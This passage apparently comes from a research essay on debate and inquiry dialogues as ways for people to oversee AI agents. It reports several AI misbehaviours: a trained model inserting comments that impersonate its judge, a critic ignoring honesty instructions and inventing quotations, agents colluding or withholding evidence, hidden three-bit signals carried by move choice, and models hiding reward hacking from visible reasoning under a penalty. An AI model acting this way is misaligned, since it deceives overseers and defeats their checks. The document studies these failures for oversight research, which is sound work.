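2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims.
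3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims. If these imply that his previous estimate was wrong in the direction Alice predicted, she gains at his expense. If it was wrong in the other direction, she loses.
4. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it, with higher stakes each time.
5. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's probabilities as the standard.

Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% probability of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, so on average she gains nothing.

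The main theorem has two parts. Let *d* be the number of levels of subclaims and ρ a measure of how fragile the argument is. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable enough, she can secure an average payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any Bob on nearly all questions. For every strategy Alice might use, there is also a Bob that limits her average payoff to

P(Alice's answer is right)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

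where η is a small error. Alice therefore loses by answering wrongly, even if she hides the flaw from herself as well.

Stability means that if each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, ρ is 4 for the claim that most studies do, because a quarter of the favorable studies would have to be flawed to overturn it. An argument that fails if any one of its 100 steps is wrong has a ρ of 100. The condition matters only when Alice is right. If her argument is too fragile, Bob can win anyway, so the protocol may reject a correct proof, but it does not become easier to get a false claim accepted. A July 2026 revision corrected the definition of stability after three of the paper's authors found an error in the main theorem.

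The theorem also has practical limits. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, an honest Alice may earn only 1/256, a weak signal for training. Bob's computation includes a factor of *q*·2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims per round, which is about 160,000 for five subclaims and more than ten billion for ten. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but gives no practical way to find one, because it uses the correct answers to construct him.

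### Debate and inquiry compared

| Premise | Inquiry | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Agents assert only what they can support from their beliefs and the record | Not assumed; each side gains by exposing the other's lies |
| Disclosure | Agents reveal everything relevant | Each side reveals what helps it |
| Incentives | None needed if agents follow the strategy | One side's gain must be the other's loss |
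| Ability | Agents find every argument their information allows | The honest side must be able to answer the other's arguments |
| Coordination | Harmless if agents follow the strategy | Defeats the purpose if one side stops challenging the other |
| Verdict | A program computes it from the record | A judge must decide the disputed point correctly |

Opposed incentives can replace the duty to disclose only when each side has the evidence that helps it. Suppose two agents debate whether a patient should have a mammogram. If both have her record, the agent arguing against the mammogram gains by revealing that she is pregnant. If only the agent arguing for the mammogram has the record, it has a reason to withhold that fact. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that two agents cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody reveals the coin.

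Debate also fails if the opponents cooperate. If Bob never challenges Alice's count of the primes, the judge has no reason to look at 15. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when they seem honest, but warned that the debaters could then collude by telling consistent lies. Even a strictly competitive score may not prevent collusion if both agents care about something outside the game.

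### Whether debate helps weaker judges

Experiments usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer and a judge decides whether to believe it. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges in several earlier experiments were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but the consultant in those experiments had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

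In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 participants across five experiments chose between two statements about little-known developments in science and technology. About half began with a false belief about the general topic. After they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is only moderately better than chance. Consultancy produced no improvement (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Groups that used a weighted vote reached 65.3%.

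AI judges gave mixed results. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance (p = 0.07). No method of combining several AI judges significantly improved their accuracy.

Human judges are also susceptible to style. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people each read a debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, fallacies, extra length or an early framing of the case to sway the reader. This shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side was right or wrong. The experiment used only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. But debaters trained to win would have reason to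 search for such manipulations.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, avoided forcing anyone to defend a false answer. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a second copy agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The table shows how debate changed the judge's macro-F1 compared with consultancy:

| Debaters | Judge | Change in points |
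|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from a single independent critique.

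Debate may matter more during training, when a model can learn to exploit its judge's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic trained alongside it, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up much better. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

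The critic did not become honest, however. Kenton and colleagues had instructed it to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because objecting earned it more reward. When they weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations. Without a word limit, it won nearly every debate by writing at length. Training that rewards winning may therefore override an instruction to be honest, which is all an inquiry protocol can offer.

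The advantage of debate also shrinks as the gap in ability grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) presents a model of oversight chains in which trusted systems supervise stronger ones, which then supervise still stronger ones. At a gap of 400 Elo points, where the stronger player in chess scores about 91%, debate succeeded 51.7% of the time. The other three methods succeeded at most 13.5% of the time, and all four did worse with larger gaps.

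A more cooperative format can work better than debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a procedure in which two models that disagree work through their differences step by step. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, the weakest judge did 6.3% better with this procedure, but two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The paper suggests that weak judges find it easier to check a consensus than to choose between sophisticated opposing arguments. Stronger judges may learn more from the conflict, and a consensus can hide that conflict if both advisers settle on the same wrong answer.

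## What an overseer can check

A hospital manager receives the results of inquiries between software agents and has to decide whether to act on them. The manager has the transcripts but took no part in the dialogues. The theorems give a reason to trust a result only if their premises hold, and the transcripts settle only some of these:

| Premise | Who can check it | What can happen if it fails |
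|---|---|---|
| Every move was legal | Anyone with the record | The theorems don't apply; one agent may have ended the dialogue alone |
| The verdict follows from the commitment stores | Anyone with the record | The verdict lacks support, though recalculating it corrects the error |
| The formulas mean what the agents wrote | Anyone with the record, but this takes judgment | The program misses a conflict or settles a different question |
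| The agents disclosed everything relevant | Someone who knows each agent's inputs | A withheld fact would have reversed the verdict |
| The facts asserted come from the agents' inputs | Someone who knows each agent's inputs | An invented fact props up a conclusion or defeats one |
| The agents believe what they assert | Nobody, from the record | The verdict rests on claims that the agents themselves would reject |
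| The agents do not communicate outside the record | Nobody, from the record | Agents agree to drop an objection, or two apparent sources are really one |

Software can run the first two checks on every dialogue, and the first is unnecessary if a program blocks illegal moves. An overseer who can vouch for at least one honest and exhaustive participant also knows that the dialogue did not close while that participant still had an objection.

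An overseer cannot settle the last two premises from the record, because an honest agent and a dishonest one can write the same words. A hidden signal doesn't need odd wording, since an agent's choice among eight legal moves can carry three bits, enough to tell an accomplice to close. In Black and Hunter's system, the belief bases, the numbering and the opening move determine every move of an exhaustive dialogue, so someone with these inputs could replay the dialogue and detect any deviation. Language models that write freely have no predetermined moves to check against, and a replay would not reveal messages that the agents exchanged elsewhere.

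### Auditing against pooled inputs

Groups of language models often fail to disclose what only one member knows, so disclosure is the premise most in need of a test. An operator who supplies the agents' inputs can test it as follows:

1. After the dialogues have ended, choose some of them at random.
2. For each one, put all the agents' inputs together and have a single reasoner answer the same question.
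3. Compare the two answers, and have a person examine every mismatch.

Choosing the sample afterwards matters, because agents that knew which dialogues the operator would audit could behave well in those alone.

Suppose the hospital runs 20,000 inquiries a year, and a dialogue fails if its verdict differs from the one that the pooled inputs support. If a share *p* of all dialogues fail, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones include no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of *p* or more with 95% confidence, the operator needs this chance to be at most 5%, which takes roughly 3/*p* dialogues without a failure. If the sample does contain failures, it has to be larger to support the same conclusion:

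| Failure rate to rule out | Sample needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |

The operator should fix the sample size in advance, because sampling until the figures look good would invalidate them. An audit of 299 dialogues would expose only 1.5% of the year's cases to pooling, which matters if the agents hold different departments' confidential records.

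To find out what caused a mismatch, an auditor can compare the dialogue's verdict with two benchmarks described in *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, 2024): the beliefs that the participants publicly asserted, and the union of their belief bases. If the assertions support the verdict but the combined belief bases do not, the agents left something out or made something up. If the assertions don't support the verdict, the agents reasoned badly from the evidence they had shared. This second kind of error can occur when language models discuss a question and vote, but not when a program computes the verdict from the record.

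The audit can mislead because the single reasoner may be wrong, as it was in about a fifth of cases when Li and colleagues gave one model all the facts. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers, the dialogues fail 5% of the time, and the single reasoner errs 10% of the time, independently. The answers will then differ in 14% of cases, and about two-thirds of those mismatches will be the single reasoner's mistakes. The operator could discover this by examining the mismatches. Shared errors are worse because they leave no mismatch to examine. If the agents and the single reasoner are copies of one model and overlook the same line in a patient's record, their answers will match. Where the inputs are already formulas, a program can compute the pooled answer and avoid both problems.

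Verdicts can also match when the agents have failed to disclose relevant facts. The original mammogram dialogue correctly returned nothing, but it would also have returned nothing, and passed the audit, if both agents had closed it immediately without asserting anything. An auditor should therefore check whether the agents disclosed the decisive facts, as well as whether the answers agree.

An audit can find a low average failure rate and still miss rare failures. If an agent withholds evidence in one dialogue in 1,000, a sample of 299 will miss it 74% of the time, and those dialogues may be the ones with the most at stake. The bound also applies only to dialogues like those sampled, so a new model or a new type of question needs a new audit. Finally, an audit can pool only what the operator supplied, so it cannot detect that a document is false, or that a model learned a relevant rule in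 training that neither the agents nor the single reasoner mentioned.

### When no further answer could matter

An audit takes place after a dialogue ends, but an overseer may also want to know during the dialogue whether it is safe to stop. A matched close depends on each agent's private judgment that it has nothing to add, and a limit on moves can end the dialogue while the verdict is wrong. A program could instead stop an inquiry once no further answer could change the verdict. *A method for efficient argument-based inquiry* (Odekerken, Testerink and Bex, 2019) defines this condition as *stability*, so that an agent can avoid unnecessary questions.

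Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information*, give an exact definition. Let *K* be the facts known so far and *Q* all the facts that an inquiry could establish, including the negation of each. The rules are fixed. A claim's status is stable if it is the same for every consistent set of facts *K*′ with

*K* ⊆ *K*′ ⊆ *Q*.

Each claim has one of four statuses. It is *unsatisfiable* if there is no argument for it, *defended* if an argument for it is accepted under the cautious grounded standard, and *out* if accepted arguments defeat every argument for it. Otherwise it is *blocked*, usually because of a tie.

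Their example concerns a web shop that may be deceiving its customers. If its address resembles that of a popular shop, it is probably a deliberate misspelling, and a deliberate misspelling suggests deception. So do unrealistically low prices. Registration with a trustmark organisation suggests that the shop is honest. All the rules rank equally, and the investigator starts out knowing only that the address looks familiar:

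| Further facts | Status of "the shop is deceptive" | Stable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Defended | No | The shop may have a trustmark, or the address may not be a misspelling |
| Misspelling; no trustmark | Defended | Yes | Nothing left to learn could attack the argument |
| No misspelling; normal prices | Out | Yes | No other argument for deception is possible |
| Misspelling; trustmark | Blocked | Yes | Arguments for and against defeat each other |

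In the second row, the investigator never needs to look at the prices. A fact is *relevant* if it belongs to some smallest set of additional facts that would make the verdict stable. At the start, the facts relevant to a stable finding of deception are the misspelling, the low prices and the absence of a trustmark. A program can use relevance to decide what to ask next and when to stop.

A stability check would have caught the omission in the 15-move mammogram dialogue if the designer had listed the surgeon's two rules and the three facts about the patient that those rules mention. With non-cyclical pain on record and nothing about pregnancy, the argument for a mammogram stands, but a "yes" to the pregnancy question would defeat it. The verdict is therefore unstable, and the program would keep the inquiry open after both agents had moved to close it. If the patient's agent answered "no",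 the verdict would become stable and the dialogue could end. If nobody knew the answer, the verdict would stay unstable, but the doctor would learn which question it depended on, which a closing move does not show.

Checking whether a verdict is stable takes more computation than finding the verdict, which takes polynomial time. Deciding stability is coNP-complete. A set of further facts that changes the verdict is a short proof that it isn't stable, but there is probably no short proof of stability in general. Deciding whether a fact is relevant is complete for the harder class Σ₂ᵖ. In practice, Odekerken and colleagues found that an exact program needed about a tenth of a second to determine stability with a real set of police rules. Deciding whether a single fact was relevant took 0.2 seconds on average and 4.8 at most. Checking stability, to know when to stop, is much easier to scale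 up than checking relevance, to know what to ask. On artificial rule sets in which all rules ranked equally, the program could determine the stability of 5,000 statements, counting negations, in about a second, but it settled relevance within a ten-minute limit in only 16 of 75 cases with 140 statements.

### Stability at the Dutch police

The police rules come from a tool that helps people in the Netherlands report online trade fraud. Odekerken (2024) describes the tool in a Utrecht University doctoral thesis, *Arguing with incomplete information*. A citizen writes an account of what happened, and the program extracts facts such as "the complainant paid", which the citizen can correct. The program then asks questions until its advice is stable. For instance, if the citizen did not pay for the product, the program can reject a claim of completed fraud without asking about the shop.

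The tool has 43 rules and 15 facts it can ask about, which allow 5,443,200 consistent combinations of answers. It uses an approximate method to avoid checking them all. Odekerken, Bex and colleagues (2022) used approximation in *Approximating Stability for Applied Argument-based Inquiry* because no efficient exact method is likely to work for every input. On the police rules, the approximate method takes 1.7 milliseconds on average. Any verdict it labels stable is stable, but it can miss some stable verdicts. In the 2025 comparison, it mislabelled 69 of 1,689 verdicts. Such errors lead the tool to ask the citizen an unnecessary question, but they cannot end an inquiry too early.

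People used the tool more than 300,000 times between its launch in September 2019 and the writing of the thesis. Its advice matched a police analyst's decision for about 85% of the complaints that citizens submitted. Some of the disagreement arose because analysts decided later and knew more, for example that the police had since classified a web shop as fraudulent. So a stable verdict can still change when someone learns a fact that was not on the list. The 85% figure excludes people who followed the tool's advice not to file a complaint, since analysts never saw their cases.

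The police have limited the damage that wrong advice can do. According to *Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud*, a November 2025 page in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the tool was still in use, citizens could ignore its advice, and the police processed every report regardless of that advice.

The same method would need a fixed list of rules and questions to tell an overseer when language models should stop. According to Odekerken, identifying the rules for fraud was fairly straightforward for the police tool, but domain experts found it hard to foresee the effects of counterarguments. Odekerken, Bex and Prakken apply stability to reasoning from precedents, which suits decisions that experts base on past cases because no written rules exist. Someone still has to list the relevant features of a case. In the evacuation example, a list that covered the river, the dam and the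 supply truck but not the fire would make the tunnel's status look settled too soon.

Stability protects against silence on a known question, but a correct verdict also depends on truthful answers. The 2025 definition treats every established fact as certain, so if an agent falsely denies the pregnancy, the verdict becomes stable and the program stops asking.

### Putting a person inside the dialogue

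An overseer could also take part in an inquiry instead of checking it from outside. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues propose inquiry dialogues between people and language models as a way to bring human values into AI decisions. In one of their examples, an assistant offers a user a beach holiday in Dubai or Miami. The user prefers Miami and, when asked why, cites Amnesty International on labour practices in Dubai. The assistant agrees to prepare a Miami itinerary and should ideally take the preference into account in later decisions.

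The proposal uses *argument schemes*, which are templates for common patterns of reasoning, and the *critical questions* that go with them. An argument for an action, for example, invites the question of whether the action would harm some other value. The paper sets out six requirements:

- Agents should choose schemes and questions strategically.
- The dialogue should lead participants to complete arguments that they have only partly stated.
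- There should be schemes and questions designed for ethical reasoning.
- There should be others for reasoning about arguments themselves, such as why one right outweighs another.
- Dialogues in which participants argue about preferences and values should be sound and complete.
- Participants should be able to make moves other than supporting and attacking arguments, and these should be able to change their beliefs.

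The last requirement applies, for example, when a user argues for banning abortion because all humans have a right to life, but also supports the death penalty. The model points out the contradiction, and the user narrows the principle to exclude people who have killed. The model should explore the options without trying to persuade the user to choose a particular one.

Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues expect soundness and completeness to hold if participants are honest and make every contribution the protocol allows. They call these assumptions reasonable because the participants share a collaborative aim. But a shared aim does not ensure disclosure. Groups of GPT-4.1 agents on HiddenBench had a common goal and still usually chose wrongly when prompted to be cooperative. People may not disclose everything either, because a preference embarrasses them or because they don't think of it until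 a question brings it up.

Requiring that beliefs can change makes the theorem harder to state, because Black and Hunter compare the outcome with belief bases that stay fixed throughout. If a user revises a principle halfway through, a designer has to decide whether the benchmark should include the old principle, the new one or both. Operators also cannot audit the human side of such a dialogue, because they have no list of the user's values to pool.

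By 2024, researchers had met some of the requirements separately. Sound and complete inquiry dialogues existed for incomplete arguments, and persuasion-style dialogues allowed reasoning about preferences, but nobody had combined the two. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues had begun to classify ethical argument schemes from the debate site Kialo. In preliminary tests, language models could identify schemes and explain their choices, though they confused similar ones, as human annotators do. Later systems address other requirements. The consultation game of Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra (2025) lets human and artificial experts inquire together. The platform of Robinson and colleagues (2026) has people and models argue under formal rules, though the rules are for persuasion, not inquiry.

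### Stated arguments and actual reasons

A person who takes part in an inquiry, or reads the record afterwards, sees the arguments that a model gives, which may not be what led the model to its conclusion. The best evidence of this gap concerns the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports that this text is not always faithful to the model's actual reasoning. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers believe OpenAI's model Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text.

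Training can widen the gap between what a model writes in its reasoning and what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, terms related to *reward hacking* (scoring well by a shortcut instead of doing the task) became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned.

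In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

These figures do not measure how often agents misstate their reasons to one another, because an assertion in a dialogue is different from a private train of thought. But training agents for inquiry could create a similar incentive. If agents lose reward whenever someone catches a doubtful premise in the record, they may learn to avoid relying on doubtful premises, or to leave them unstated and reach the same conclusion by an argument that looks better.

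A defender of inquiry dialogues can reply that an agent's motives don't affect whether its argument is sound. Even if an agent recommends North Hill only because its owner sells tents there, the bridge will still flood if the river is high, the dam is about to release water and the connecting rule is correct. Similarly, a reader can check a proof without knowing why the mathematician wanted the theorem to be true. The commitment stores fit this view because they record what an agent must defend and omit its motives.

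The comparison with mathematics holds only in part, because a further fact can defeat an argument in an inquiry even when its premises are all true, which can't happen to a valid proof. Whether an agent mentions that fact may depend on its motive. An overseer who judged the 15-move mammogram dialogue by its content would approve the mammogram, because the record doesn't show that the patient's agent knew of a reason against it.

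An agent's motives also matter when the overseer has to take a premise on trust. If only one agent has seen the dam report, the overseer has only that agent's word for what it contains, and any interest the agent has in the outcome is a reason to doubt its account. An overseer who could read the report could ignore that interest.

The reply is weakest when an overseer wants to predict what an agent will do next. Suppose the tent seller's agent has argued well for North Hill ten times, always citing floods. An overseer who thought floods were its reason would expect it to recommend West City when the river is low, but the agent will look for another argument for North Hill.
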